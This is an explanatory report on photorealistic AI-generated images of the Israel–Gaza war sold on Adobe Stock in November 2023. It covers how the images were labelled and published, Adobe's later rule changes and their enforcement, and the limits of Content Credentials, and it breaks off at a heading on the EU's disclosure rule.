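# AI-generated images of the Israel–Gaza war on Adobe Stock, November 2023

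## What was for sale on Adobe Stock, and how did it get there?

On 1 November 2023, the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe, the American software company that makes Photoshop, was selling realistic AI-generated pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas, then in its fourth week. The pictures were on Adobe Stock, a stock image marketplace where people upload pictures and customers pay for a licence to publish them. Cam Wilson, who wrote the report, singled out a picture of a missile attack on a city, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI", which came up first in a search for "Palestine". The picture was photorealistic, meaning it looked like a photograph, but an AI model had generated it from a text prompt or another picture. Wilson found that a handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters had published it without marking it as AI-generated.

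Adobe Stock had many more images like it. Wilson mentioned protests, fighting on the ground and children running away from bomb blasts. Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel* also described fake explosions inside Israel, devastated streets supposedly hit by a rocket from Gaza, and a picture titled "Destroyed buildings in Gaza town of Gaza strip in Israel, Affected by war", which gets the geography wrong. *Fact check* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, found images of smoke clouds behind the Al-Aqsa Mosque. The Forward's *Fake images of the war in Israel and Gaza* describes several nearly identical images of a mother and child in a field of rubble. The woman wore a hijab in some but not others, and her coat was sometimes dark and sometimes light, but the child's shirt was always orange.

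The pictures varied in quality. Vice thought some were obviously computer-generated, and The Forward found a set of stock pictures of Jerusalem in flames with a flying saucer over the Old City. Nick Heer wrote in Pixel Envy's *Adobe Stock Contains Generative Images of War and Horror* that he also found AI images when he searched for Russia and Ukraine, September 11 and World War II.

### How the marketplace works

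Almost anyone can become an Adobe Stock contributor and upload pictures. Contributors must own the rights to each picture, and they write the title and keywords that help customers find it. Moderators then review each file by hand. Adobe says they consider legal standards, technical quality, the accuracy of the title and keywords, commercial value, aesthetics, and whether the collection already has something similar. Only the check on titles is very relevant to war pictures. Moderators approved an AI image called "Large explosion illuminating the skyline in Palestine", which a strict check might have kept out because there was no such explosion.

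Customers pay to license pictures. They include journalists and bloggers, though The Forward notes that stock pictures are meant for recipes, think pieces and other general topics, not breaking news. Adobe's rules make a similar distinction. Individual contributors may submit "illustrative editorial", Adobe's term for conceptual pictures to go with articles on current events, but only partner agencies may submit pictures that document the events themselves. Adobe's *Editorial Requirements* set conditions for those pictures, including that they must not misrepresent the event.

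The AI images of the war were outside that arrangement, in the general collection. When Heer filtered the site to show only editorial pictures, the war scenes disappeared, and the few results with an AI tag seemed to be real photographs about AI. With the filter off, customers saw real and AI-generated pictures side by side. Adobe did label the AI images "Generated with AI" on its own pages. Thubron reported in *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock* that the label appeared only after a customer clicked on a picture to download it or read more about it.

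Contributors get 33% of the net price of each licence. Thubron, writing for the technology site TechSpot, put this at between 33 cents and $26.40 a download, and other sources support both figures. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*, in its July 2026 version, gives 33 cents as the minimum for a newer contributor when the buyer subscribes to 350 or more pictures a month. The upper figure is 33% of $79.99, a price that Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling A.I.-Generated Images* records for an AI image on the site. Adobe's worked example is near the bottom of the range, with the contributor earning 99 cents a picture when a customer pays $29.99 a month for ten.

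### The rules from December 2022 to July 2023

Adobe tested AI images before announcing on 5 December 2022 that it would sell them. *Is AI Killing the Stock Industry?*, a post by Stock Performer, a company that analyses sales for stock photographers, dates the first ones to that summer. Sarah Casillas, an Adobe director, said in Axios' *Adobe will sell AI-made stock images* (2022) that the trial pictures met the company's quality standards and had been "performing well". Getty Images, a large competitor, had announced in September that it would refuse AI images because of the legal risks, whereas Adobe promised to indemnify buyers against legal challenges. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Will Now Let Contributors Sell AI-Generated Artwork* (2022) reported that AI images would go through the same moderation as other content and earn the same royalties.

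Adobe's conditions for AI-generated images were fairly strict at first. Mat Hayward, an Adobe employee who deals with contributors on the company's forum, wrote in *Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content* (2022) that Adobe was accepting "illustrations" made with generative AI. Two months later contributors were still getting the details wrong, and Hayward spelled them out in *Generative AI submission guidelines* (2023). Contributors had to tick a box declaring the use of generative AI and put the words "generative AI" in the title and keywords. They had to choose "illustration" as the file type, even if the picture looked like a photo. A picture of an invented person also needed a property release, a signed form confirming that the person was not real.

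Adobe relaxed these conditions in two steps during the summer of 2023. On 14 June, Hayward told contributors in *Update to metadata requirements for generative AI content* (2023) that they could stop adding "generative AI" to titles and keywords, so labelling then depended on the checkbox. Adobe made the change because it had launched a search filter for AI images, which buyers had been requesting for months, and a notice on its customer pages.

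In a second step, on 20 July, Adobe Stock began letting contributors file an AI image as a photo if it looked as though a camera could have made it and they ticked the AI box (*Two updates for submitting generative AI content*, 2023). A second checkbox, for fictional people and property, replaced the release form. Stock Performer had suggested in the spring that the "illustration" category was steering AI images towards buyers who wanted illustrations, but after the July change a photorealistic war scene could be listed with the photographs.

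This sequence largely explains why some of the titles reporters found in November mentioned AI and others did not. Adobe required the words "generative AI" in titles before 14 June, then made them optional, and by late July was advising contributors on its help page to leave them out. One contributor objected that other picture agencies still required them, and Hayward replied that the advice was "more a suggestion than a mandate". So a title ending in "generative AI" could mean that the file was an older upload, that the contributor also sold it elsewhere, or that they preferred to be clear.

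Crikey did not report when the contributor uploaded the picture of the missile attack, so it could be older than the war. Waits for review were long that summer, up to two months according to a forum volunteer who cited Hayward, but one prolific contributor said Adobe usually reviewed their AI work within days.

A title without the words is also no evidence that the contributor was hiding anything. Kylie Kirschner of Business Insider found an AI image of a distressed woman titled "Wounded Israeli woman clings to military man, begging for help", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI-generated Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict* (2023). Adobe said the pictures in question had the required AI label. So the contributor had followed Adobe's labelling rule, but a customer who read only the title would not have learned that the picture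 was AI-generated.

Vice found that Adobe's guidelines did not say whether contributors should upload images of ongoing violent conflicts. Adobe did not bar AI images with titles implying an actual news event until 21 November, three weeks after Crikey's report.

Two of the older rules might have had some of the same effect. Engadget's *Adobe accepts AI-generated stock art, with limits* reported in December 2022 that contributors could not use misleading descriptions, and AI Business' *Adobe to Offer AI-Generated Stock Images* listed works showing real places among those Adobe had banned. But Adobe seems to have treated places as a question of intellectual property. Under the guidelines that Vice quoted, contributors were to avoid prompts based on "people, places, or property" unless they had the legal right to use them. The owner of a famous building might sue, but an imaginary street in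 Gaza has no obvious owner whose permission a contributor would need, so a moderator checking for legal trouble would have had little reason to reject an image of one.

### How many pictures there were, and why contributors made them

*These look like prizewinning photos. They're AI fakes* (Oremus and Verma, The Washington Post, 2023) gives the fullest count, based on searches of the site around 21 November. A search for "Gaza" returned some 13,000 pictures, more than 3,000 of them labelled as AI-generated. "Ukraine war" returned more than 15,000 AI images. The site also had hundreds of AI-generated images of Black Lives Matter protesters and dozens of the wildfires on Maui, some strikingly similar to photojournalists' work. On Shutterstock, a rival marketplace, "Gaza" returned about 130 labelled AI images, and few were as photorealistic as Adobe's.

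These are counts of search results, so they include crude pictures as well as convincing ones. Nobody seems to have counted how many could pass for news photographs. The counts also leave out unlabelled AI images. Several of the top results for "Gaza" looked AI-generated to the Post's reporters but had no label, including a series of images of frightened children carrying their belongings out of a smoking neighbourhood. Thubron had said earlier in the month that all AI images on Adobe Stock were labelled. The reporters were judging by eye, but if they were right, that statement was inaccurate.

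Some of the missing labels may have been accidents. Contributors with large portfolios often upload titles and keywords in a spreadsheet, which, as one pointed out on the forum in June, had no column for the AI checkbox. Anyone who mixed AI images with other work had to tick the box by hand. Under the old rules, an image would still have had "generative AI" in its title if the contributor forgot to tick the box, but after June it could end up with no label.

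AI images were also far more common under "Gaza" than on the site as a whole. *4.5% of Adobe Stock Catalog is Now AI*, in the contributor newsletter The Microstock Life Wrap, counted 16.3 million AI images among 334.6 million on 18 September 2023, or about one in twenty. Two months later, the Post's figures for "Gaza" come to nearly one in four. The comparison is rough because the collection was growing quickly in between, but growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap may be partly due to Adobe's rules, which barred individual contributors, including photographers in Gaza, from uploading pictures of the bombing as news but let them upload AI-generated imitations as ordinary stock.

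The growth put pressure on the moderators. One contributor wrote in June 2023 that they had uploaded 7,177 pictures since April and that Adobe had reviewed 100 of them. The growth has continued. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) cites stock photographer Robert Kneschke's counts of 8.5 million AI images in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025. Adobe disputes the share of AI images that Kneschke's figures imply.

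Money is the obvious reason for all this uploading, and news reports usually cite Stock Performer's estimate of the earnings. In the spring of 2023, the company estimated that an AI image on Adobe Stock earned its contributor an average of 17 cents a month, about four and a half times the 3.75 cents for files of all kinds. PetaPixel publicised the estimate in June in *AI Images Are Outperforming Photos on Adobe Stock* (2023) and repeated it in November in *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict*.

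The estimate is based on limited data. It covers only Stock Performer customers who agreed to share their data, and only about 13% of the customers uploading to Adobe Stock had tried AI images. The reliable data spanned roughly half a year. Stock Performer called the result a preliminary snapshot.

Only 9% of AI images had sold even once, compared with 13% of all files. Each download of an AI image brought in $1.94, compared with $1.22 overall, which explains only part of the gap in monthly earnings. If the averages are comparable, the rest must come from AI images being downloaded nearly three times as often per file. A minority of the AI images sold repeatedly, while most never sold.

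Those bestsellers were mostly abstract backgrounds and wallpaper-style illustrations. The few photorealistic pictures among them tended to show food, buildings or portraits. The estimate also predates the war by several months, and neither Crikey nor The Washington Post gave sales figures for the war pictures. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that anyone made much money from selling them.

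The low earnings per image help explain why there were so many pictures. At 17 cents a month, one image brings in about $2 a year, and a thousand bring in about $170 a month. Making another version of a picture with an image generator costs almost nothing, and so few files sold at all that a contributor had good reason to upload the mother and child with the hijab, without it, and in a lighter coat.

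## Who published the pictures as if they were photographs?

Nobody has shown that a major news organisation passed off one of Adobe's AI images of the war as a photograph. The publishers that reporters found were mostly small websites. Crikey's original article mentioned only a "handful of small online news outlets, blogs and newsletters". Wilson did not name them, and said it was unclear whether they knew the picture of the missile attack was fake.

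Other reporters described the picture's spread in similar terms. Vice wrote of "a few small blogs and websites", and Business Insider, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, mentioned some smaller websites and social media posts. According to The Forward, the technology site Futurism found several small news outlets using AI images of the war, including one of black smoke rising from a city. These reports add little to the count because they mostly cite Crikey and discuss the same picture.

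DW did its own search and found two more cases. Using a reverse image search, which looks for web pages carrying a given picture, it found one of Adobe's AI images on NewsBreak with no indication that it was AI-generated. NewsBreak is an American news aggregator, so the picture may have come with another outlet's article. DW also found that the European Parliamentary Research Service, which writes briefings for members of the European Parliament, had illustrated an online text about the conflict with an unlabelled AI image from Adobe Stock. This is arguably the most embarrassing of the confirmed cases because, although the service is not a news outlet, its readers have good reason to trust it.

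DW found other AI images of the war on news sites but did not link them to Adobe. A Bulgarian online newspaper used one of soldiers waving Israeli flags among bombed-out houses. In February 2024, DW reported that AI images of children huddled in mud had appeared on news sites including the Palestinian Information Center and Nordhessen-Journal, a regional German outlet. Ayesha Jehangir, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, assumed in the university's *Photographic truth?* that Nordhessen-Journal had mistaken them for authentic stock photos. That is plausible, but DW did not say where the site got them.

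### How a handful became "the news"

The claim had grown by 2 November, the day after Crikey's report, when Cyber Daily's *AI-generated pictures of the Israel-Hamas war being sold by Adobe* (2023) said the picture of the missile attack had appeared on "a large number of news publications". The evidence was a reverse image search, which is a poor way to count uses of a picture because the results can include others that only look similar. Crikey had captioned its own screenshot of a Google search as showing similar real photographs.

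The results can also include pages that published the picture to warn people about it. Nick Heer opened the articles in Crikey's screenshot and wrote on Pixel Envy that most seemed to be using the picture as an example of an AI image, while a couple did not acknowledge that it was AI-generated. In a later post, he described "a couple of sketchy blog posts" and a few pages that referred to an Off Guardian article about how realistic AI images could look. Heer considers Off Guardian a conspiracy theory site, but he thought this use of the picture was reasonable.

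Some of the later wording went well beyond the evidence. Thubron began his TechSpot report by saying that news publishers had bought the pictures and were "passing them off as real", which suggests that they knew the pictures were AI-generated. Later in the report, he repeated Crikey's description of small outlets and said it was unclear whether they knew. The Register, a British technology site, ended its headline with "then the news published them", according to *Adobe sells fake AI-generated Israel-Hamas war images* (2023), Best of AI's summary of the article.

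Jukic (2023), in *Media Outlets Run Fake AI-generated Images of Israel-Hamas Conflict*, accused outlets of using fakes "blatantly" and supposed that they had removed Adobe's label after buying the pictures. The article's only example is the one Crikey had found. Neither Jukic nor Thubron gave evidence that the sites had paid for a licence. Some could have copied the picture from another website and never seen Adobe's label.

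The most serious claim comes from Stealth Optional, a technology site, which said that Sky News and The Daily Star had used the picture as the cover image for news stories. None of the other reports supports this. The writer may have seen those outlets' names beside real photographs in Crikey's screenshot and assumed that they had published the AI image, but this is a guess. The claim is too weak to rely on without a link or a copy of either page.

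### What Nick Heer found

Heer thought reporters had not worked hard enough to find out how these images were being used. He spent a few nights in November 2023 looking into it himself and published the results on Pixel Envy in *So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories*.

He searched Adobe Stock for terms like "Russia Ukraine war", "Israel Palestine" and "September 11", kept only the results marked as AI-generated, and sorted them by number of downloads. He then ran a Google reverse image search on popular images that looked to him like photographs. When he found a person or organisation using one, he asked whether they knew that Adobe had marked it as AI-generated and what they thought about using AI images.

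Heer found few cases of a legitimate news organisation presenting an AI image in an article as a photo of the event, and none at a high-profile publisher. His searches for the wars in Ukraine and Gaza turned up an AI image that Now Habersham, a small news site in the US state of Georgia, had used with an opinion piece. Its publisher, Joy Purcell, told him they had "overlooked the notation that it was A.I.-generated" and would never publish such images intentionally. The site replaced the image with a real photograph. Two other small but reputable outlets, one in the United States and one in Japan, had used similar images and did not reply to him.

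He had more luck with natural disasters. He searched for wildfires in British Columbia and Hawaii, flooding in Greece and Spain, and typhoons in East Asia, and found unmarked AI images in four places:

- an article in the Sheffield Telegraph, a British local newspaper
- Futura, a French science site
- a news site for the debt servicing industry
- a page of the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science

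Only the Sheffield paper's publisher answered. Claire Lewis, editor of its sister title, the Sheffield Star, said that any AI image "should say that in the caption" and promised to have the picture removed.

Heer described seven cases at news or specialist sites, only three of which involved a war. He also found many fake local news sites using AI images, but did not say how many. These sites could account for more of the deceptive use than legitimate outlets do. Their owners have less reason than editors at real newspapers to be embarrassed by a fake picture.

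Other uses had little to do with news. Small businesses had posted AI images of firefighters and destroyed towers to commemorate September 11, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs had put an AI image in a newsletter. Neither the businesses nor the department answered Heer's questions. He considered these uses less serious than putting an AI image in a report on a specific current event, because the pictures served as ordinary stock illustrations.

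Heer found no large publishers that had presented the pictures as photographs, which did not much surprise him. Adobe is a much smaller supplier of editorial photography than Getty Images or the Associated Press, and its editorial filter hid the AI images.

### How much the check could miss

Heer called his work a "light survey" and said it was not comprehensive. He did not report how many images he checked, so it is impossible to calculate what share ended up in news articles. He sensibly started with the most downloaded images, but would have missed a less popular one that a news site had used. Google's search covers only pages it has indexed, which leaves out print newspapers and many newsletters and social media posts.

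The AI filter was another limitation, because it would have missed images that contributors had failed to declare as AI-generated, like the unlabelled ones that The Washington Post noticed later that month. An editor who licensed one of those would not have seen an AI label.

Heer therefore probably undercounted. His finding about high-profile publishers is more reliable than his finding about small ones, though, because Google indexes large news sites thoroughly and their readers and competitors are quick to point out mistakes.

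The Washington Post reached a similar conclusion about two weeks later. It reported that people had quickly debunked the picture Crikey found, and that there was so far no indication that it or other AI stock images had gone viral or misled many people. The Post did not explain how it had checked, so its statement is weaker evidence than a study of the images' audience.

The AI images of the war that did reach large audiences seem to have spread mainly through social media. DW described one of a father with five children in front of rubble, which people had seen hundreds of thousands of times on X and Instagram. The Post traced another, which the actress Rosie O'Donnell had shared, to a TikTok slide show with 1.3 million views. The slide show's creator had made the images with Microsoft Bing, starting from a real photo. Tommaso Canetta of the European Digital Media Observatory told DW that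 old pictures and videos reshared misleadingly produced far more disinformation than AI images did.

Runge (2024), in *Israel, Palästina und Bilder-Fragen*, describes a large newsroom's mistake with a stock picture. On 14 December 2023, the German news site Spiegel Online published a picture that seemed to show the Israeli and Palestinian flags flying side by side in Jerusalem. Runge, a researcher at the University of Cologne, doubted such a place existed, since it would be one of the most visited spots in the city. She found the picture on iStock, a stock site owned by Getty Images, with no indication that it was a montage. The same contributor was selling another picture with an identical background and Israeli flag but a different second flag.

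Runge does not say that anyone used AI to make the montage, and Spiegel Online had replaced it with a news photograph by 1 February 2024. But the case is a reason to be cautious about Heer's result. A well-known newsroom published an unmarked montage that a specialist recognised as impossible, so it could presumably make the same mistake with an AI image.

### How the label gets lost

The title of the missile picture and the AI notice were text on Adobe's site, not part of the picture, so the AI label could disappear without a publisher removing anything.

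Customers could easily scroll past many AI images without seeing the notice, because in November 2023 it appeared only after a click. When Runge searched the German site in February 2024, a small "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, appeared in the corner of a picture when she moved the mouse over it. Adobe also put a label beside a picture when a customer went to license it, but Purcell's answer suggests that this was not always enough. The Forward thought someone in a hurry who did not pay for Getty's expensive editorial subscription was most likely to make the mistake.

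The customer then downloaded a file that looked like any other photograph. Adobe was promoting Content Credentials, signed metadata meant to keep information about a picture's origin attached to it, but a reader would not see that metadata in the picture itself. If one person at a publication chose the picture and another put it on the page, the second might never have visited Adobe's site.

The publisher then chose the caption. Adobe's additional terms for Adobe Stock (Adobe, 2019) required customers who used a picture editorially to credit it in the form "Author Name / stock.adobe.com". Cyber Daily gives the contributor's name as Scheidle-Design, so a correct credit would have been "Scheidle-Design / stock.adobe.com". From this, readers could tell that the picture came from a stock site, but not that it was AI-generated, and they might well have taken Scheidle-Design for the photographer.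 Adobe later said that publishers should clearly mark stock content in editorial use, according to DIY Photography's *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*, but that still left the marking to the publisher.

Readers of the article saw a realistic picture, perhaps with a caption and a credit, but not its original title or Adobe's notice. A reverse image search might have led them to the picture's Adobe Stock page, but it might also have returned real photographs of similar explosions, as Crikey's search did, and made the fake seem more believable.

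Some customers may never have seen an AI label. Heer found a few of the images marked as AI-generated on Adobe Stock for sale on other stock sites with no disclaimer. He reasoned that either the contributors had wrongly marked real photographs as AI-generated on Adobe Stock, or the other sites were less strict. If the other sites were less strict, a publisher who bought a picture there could not have known from the sales page that it was fake.

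The Forward found a related problem on iStock, which did not accept images from major AI generators such as Midjourney but did accept computer renderings. A picture of smoke rising from Jerusalem's Old City was titled "aerial view", with "3D rendering" in small type. Videos of a nuclear bomb exploding in Jerusalem or Tel Aviv had no such notice, although viewers could be expected to realize the explosions weren't real. iStock later seemed to be taking down some of the more inflammatory pictures.

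Adobe's "Editorial" filter could have prevented many of these mistakes, since it hid the AI images of the war. But customers had to select it themselves, and Pixel Envy noted that they could not make it the default for their account. They could not exclude AI images by default either. Heer suggested that Adobe let customers save default filters. In the meantime, he made a link that editors could bookmark, which opened an empty search with the editorial filter on.

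## What did Adobe say and change, and did it work?

Adobe first responded that contributors had followed its existing rules, which required a label on every AI image. The images reporters asked about had one. Adobe also told The Washington Post that the images were conceptual illustrations, which customers should not pass off as photojournalism. Its spokesperson, Kevin Fu, pointed to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group of companies and publishers that promotes Content Credentials. This metadata was meant to identify a picture as AI-generated even after it left Adobe's site.

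This was a reasonable defence of how Adobe had treated its customers, but a weaker defence of the whole system, because some images of Gaza apparently had no label and labels were easily lost before publication.

Craig Peters, the CEO of Getty Images, objected that Adobe relied on contributors to label their own work and that anyone using a picture could easily remove the label. Peters runs a competitor, but the unlabelled images support his first point. On his second, users didn't even have to remove the label, because the downloaded picture never contained it. He wanted the companies that make image generators to build permanent watermarks into the pictures, though he admitted that the technology was unfinished.

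Win Without War, an American campaign group, wanted Adobe to stop selling AI images of war altogether. Its petition, *Tell Adobe CEO*, came out days after Adobe tightened its rules in late November. The group called the new rules a positive step but argued that "Adobe can never control how these images are used after the point of sale". According to DIY Photography, Adobe's Matt Smith, who announced the rules, conceded much the same but thought more transparency would help.

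A ban on the subject would have been easier to enforce in one respect, because moderators can see soldiers and rubble whatever an image's title says. But it would also have excluded fairly harmless pictures, such as an illustration for an essay about war in general. It would have done little about the AI images of the war that people were already sharing on social media and that had not come from a stock site.

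### What Getty and Shutterstock did instead

Getty banned AI images in 2022 because of copyright concerns, not fake news. Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a company statement about "open questions" over who owns a model's output and unsettled rights in the pictures used to train it. The ban did not cover 3D renderings, which fits what The Forward found on iStock a year later. By November 2023, Getty also had its own AI image generator, built with the chipmaker Nvidia. Getty said it had trained the generator only on its creative pictures, not its photojournalism.

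Shutterstock also refuses AI images from contributors, but sells ones made with its own generator. It refuses contributors' images because, according to its *Content Policy Updates*, they cannot prove that they own what a model produced, and Shutterstock cannot check which model they used or whether the artists behind its training data were paid. The company adds images that customers make with its own generator to its collection for others to license, as it explained to contributors in April 2024. These probably account for at least some of the about 130 labelled AI images that the Post found on Shutterstock under "Gaza".

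Shutterstock's approach has an advantage over Adobe's because the company knows which images came from its own generator and can label them without relying on a contributor to tick a box. But a contributor to Shutterstock or Getty could still upload an AI image made elsewhere and say it was a photograph.

Neither company seems to have relaxed its ban on AI-generated submissions from contributors. Getty Images tells prospective Getty and iStock contributors that it does not accept files created or modified with generative AI models, including Adobe's Firefly, although it allows limited retouching with AI tools. It prohibits AI editing tools for news pictures, except for conventional retouching of staged portraits.

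Juniper (2026), in *"Always AI-free" says iStock*, points out that iStock promises pictures made by humans and then encourages customers to change them with AI. A picture licensed from iStock could therefore start as a real photograph and be partly artificial by the time readers see it. A merger might have led Getty and Shutterstock to adopt common rules, but according to Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, Getty abandoned the $3.7 billion deal in mid-2026 after a regulatory obstacle in the UK.

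### The four changes and the rule on titles

On 21 November 2023, Adobe announced four changes:

- Contributors could not submit AI images with titles implying that they showed an actual newsworthy event.
- Customers could not use Adobe Stock content editorially to mislead or deceive people.
- Adobe would make it easier to tell which images were AI-generated before licensing them.
- Adobe planned to attach Content Credentials to AI images that customers downloaded.

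Light Stalking also quotes a broader statement by Smith: "Adobe Stock content is not real-world journalistic content". He said news media should never use it to depict newsworthy events. That description does not fit the whole site, because Adobe's partner agencies supply documentary news pictures. His position is also stricter than the new policy, which allowed editorial use if publishers clearly marked the content.

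Adobe could remove a picture that broke the newsworthy-event rule or close the contributor's account. Mat Hayward told contributors about the rule the next day in *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines* (2023). Some replied that it was a shame anyone needed to be told, and a forum volunteer said she had argued with contributors who saw no harm in "pretending" that their AI images showed real events.

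The title of one picture in the Post's article very likely broke the rule. It began "Poor orphan child in destroyed city in Palestine Israel war conflict" and also included "Humanitarian crisis concept" and "Generative AI". Another forum volunteer said the rule prohibited naming an AI image after a war somewhere "like Ukraine or Palestine", which is almost exactly what this title did. It named a real place and a war then in its seventh week, though the contributor could have argued that the last two phrases made it clear to customers that the picture showed an idea, not an event.

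If the contributor shortened the title to "Poor orphan child in destroyed city. Humanitarian crisis concept", it would probably pass, because it doesn't name a place or an event. But a publisher could still put the same picture at the top of a report on Gaza. The contributor could also leave out "generative AI", since Adobe had made those words optional in June.

The shorter title would still help, because an editor searching for "Gaza" in a hurry would be less likely to find the picture, unless "Gaza" remained a keyword. Adobe mentioned only titles in its announcement, so a contributor might have kept the keyword and hoped that the moderator checking keywords for accuracy would let it through.

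Adobe later dealt with this gap. An earlier version of Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ* applied the rule to keywords as well as titles, and by June 2026 the *Generative AI content guidelines* had extended it to prompts. A neutral title would no longer be enough to comply if the contributor had asked an image generator for an orphan in the ruins of Gaza. However, the guidelines do not ask contributors to submit their prompts, so a moderator looking at a child in an unnamed ruined city would have no way of knowing what the contributor had typed.

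The same guidelines bar contributors from describing or depicting locations in ways that may confuse customers. This rule could apply to the images DW found of smoke behind the Al-Aqsa Mosque, because the building is recognisable. It is less useful for the picture of the orphan, because the city shown could be anywhere.

Contributors could also overlook the rule. When Adobe updated its contributor FAQ in June 2026, it left newsworthy events off the list of what titles and keywords must not contain, although it told readers to follow the full guidelines. Adobe does say in the FAQ that AI content cannot go into the Illustrative Editorial collection, but it still wants photorealistic images for the general collection. Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines*, updated in September 2026, promote AI as a way to make photos "without the limitations of casting, location, or equipment".

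### Enforcement and the growth in supply

The day after the announcement, the Post found thousands of AI images still on the site, some without labels. This does not prove that the rule had failed, because it banned only certain titles and still allowed AI images of war, and Adobe could not have checked the whole collection overnight. The missing labels reflect worse on Adobe, which had required them for almost a year.

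In 2024, Adobe said it had tripled its moderation team and introduced technology to help check new submissions and audit the existing collection. It said the audit had led it to reclassify or remove more than 100,000 assets. Adobe did not say how many of these it had removed, or how many had broken the newsworthy-event rule rather than another policy.

It is therefore hard to tell how much of the problem Adobe had dealt with. The Post had counted about 18,000 labelled AI images under "Gaza" and "Ukraine war", so the 100,000 could include all of them or very few. A forum volunteer put the number of AI assets in the collection at more than 50 million in March 2024, and 100,000 is about 0.2% of that. Repeating the Post's searches and reading the titles would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one.

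Adobe's other measures in 2024 were mostly about artists' rights. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) reported that contributors could not use the names of artists, known people or fictional characters in titles, keywords or prompts. Adobe also introduced a button that let anyone report a picture. It described the button as a way to flag artists' names and possible intellectual property infringements, and did not mention fake news events.

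Meanwhile, the number of AI images on Adobe Stock rose about 37-fold in two years, to 313 million in April 2025, by Robert Kneschke's count. PetaPixel reported that he counted 342 million photographs that were not AI-generated at that point. He calculated that Adobe had accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025, or nearly a million a day. At that rate, contributors would replace 100,000 assets in under three hours.

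Adobe disputes Kneschke's percentage of AI images but did not give PetaPixel a figure of its own. In April 2026, Adobe (2026) described its collection as nearly a billion images, videos, music tracks and other items. That is consistent with Kneschke's total of 655 million a year earlier, but it doesn't show what share was made with AI. Even if his AI count were twice the true number, the number of AI images would have grown about eighteenfold in two years. A moderation team three times as large would struggle to keep up with that growth without a lot of help from software.

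Upload limits may have done more to slow this growth than the rule on titles. Contributors reported a wave of rejections in early 2025, usually because Adobe already had similar content, and one said their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less. In May, Adobe introduced upload limits based on each contributor's sales, past acceptance rate and other factors. A volunteer in *New submission limits for Adobe Stock contributors* (2025) said contributors would find out their weekly limit when they reached it.

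By June 2026, Adobe was also telling contributors to submit no more than three similar versions of a picture. That would have restricted the series of mothers and children in rubble that The Forward found in 2023. But Adobe presented these limits as a way to improve the quality and variety of its collection, and they apply to pictures of any subject.

### What changed for customers

The ban on misleading editorial use gave Adobe a clear reason to withdraw a customer's right to use a picture if the customer used clearly labelled content to deceive people. This might deter a publisher who wanted to keep a good relationship with Adobe, but Adobe would first have to learn about the misuse, and by then many readers might have seen the picture. The ban also gave Adobe little power over someone who copied the picture from another website and never had a licence.

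Adobe's threat to withdraw licences was aimed at deliberate deception, but the only publisher that explained its use of an AI war image to Nick Heer called it an oversight. Adobe's advice to mark stock content was more relevant to such mistakes. Adobe strengthened that advice in 2024, saying that publishers "must" mark stock content in editorial use, where Smith had said "should". Adobe repeated its threat but gave no example of carrying it out.

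Readers of Adobe's simpler explanations could miss the policy. Adobe's June 2026 summary for contributors, *How customers can use your content*, mentions bans on pornographic and illegal uses but not on misleading editorial uses. It also says customers do not have to credit the contributor. The summary is not the licence itself, so the omission does not show that Adobe dropped the policy.

The third change, clearer labels, was better suited to preventing honest mistakes. By early 2025, the notice on AI images also included a warning that editorial use must not be misleading. An editor who saw this while choosing a picture for a news story would at least have a reason to consider whether the picture could mislead readers.

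Not every customer saw the labels. In March 2024, a frequent Adobe Stock customer complained on the forum that colleagues put together boards of pictures for them, and only an occasional title showed which were AI-generated. The customer asked Adobe to require the words in titles again or add an icon. The volunteer who replied thought Adobe was unlikely to restore the requirement and suggested that the customer's organisation find a way to identify the pictures.

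Clearer labels also do not help when a contributor fails to declare an image. *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use* (2025) is a complaint on Adobe's forum by someone working on an environmental documentary series that could not use AI images. On closer inspection, they concluded that at least three of the ten video previews they had downloaded were AI-generated. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, but it suggests that undeclared AI content was still a problem two years after Adobe's announcement.

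### Do Content Credentials survive publication?

Of the four changes, only Content Credentials could have helped people who never visited Adobe Stock. They can record who made a picture, which tools they used and whether they used AI. Software adds this record when someone exports or downloads a file, and can add to it after later edits. A cryptographic signature lets people detect changes to the record.

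The signature does not guarantee that the original information was true. If a contributor made a picture with another company's generator, removed any metadata and left Adobe's AI box unticked, Adobe might not know the picture was AI-generated. Content Credentials therefore do not fully resolve Peters's objection to letting contributors label their own work.

It is unclear whether Adobe kept its promise to attach Content Credentials to every AI image that customers download. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* lists Adobe Stock among the products where they are available, but that doesn't necessarily mean every downloaded AI image has them. Adobe did not mention them when it listed the "critical changes" it had made to the marketplace in 2024. More recently, Adobe has said that its apps automatically attach this kind of metadata when people use qualifying generative AI tools. That would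 cover a picture made in Photoshop, but not necessarily one that a contributor made elsewhere and sold on Adobe Stock.

Even if a downloaded image has Content Credentials, they may not survive publication, because a website can strip the metadata from a file when someone uploads it. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials*, the credentials can be stored in the file, in Adobe's online database or in both. If the database has a copy, a reader can upload the picture to Adobe's Inspect tool, which looks for visually similar pictures and shows their credentials as possible matches.

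This could be very useful to a fact-checker, but most readers would check a picture only if they already suspected it. Adobe does not automatically put a visible AI label on pictures, and it lets other platforms decide whether to show the metadata. The metadata can also cause confusion about real photographs, as The New York Times warned freelancers using Photoshop 2027, according to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026).

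### The EU's disclosure rule

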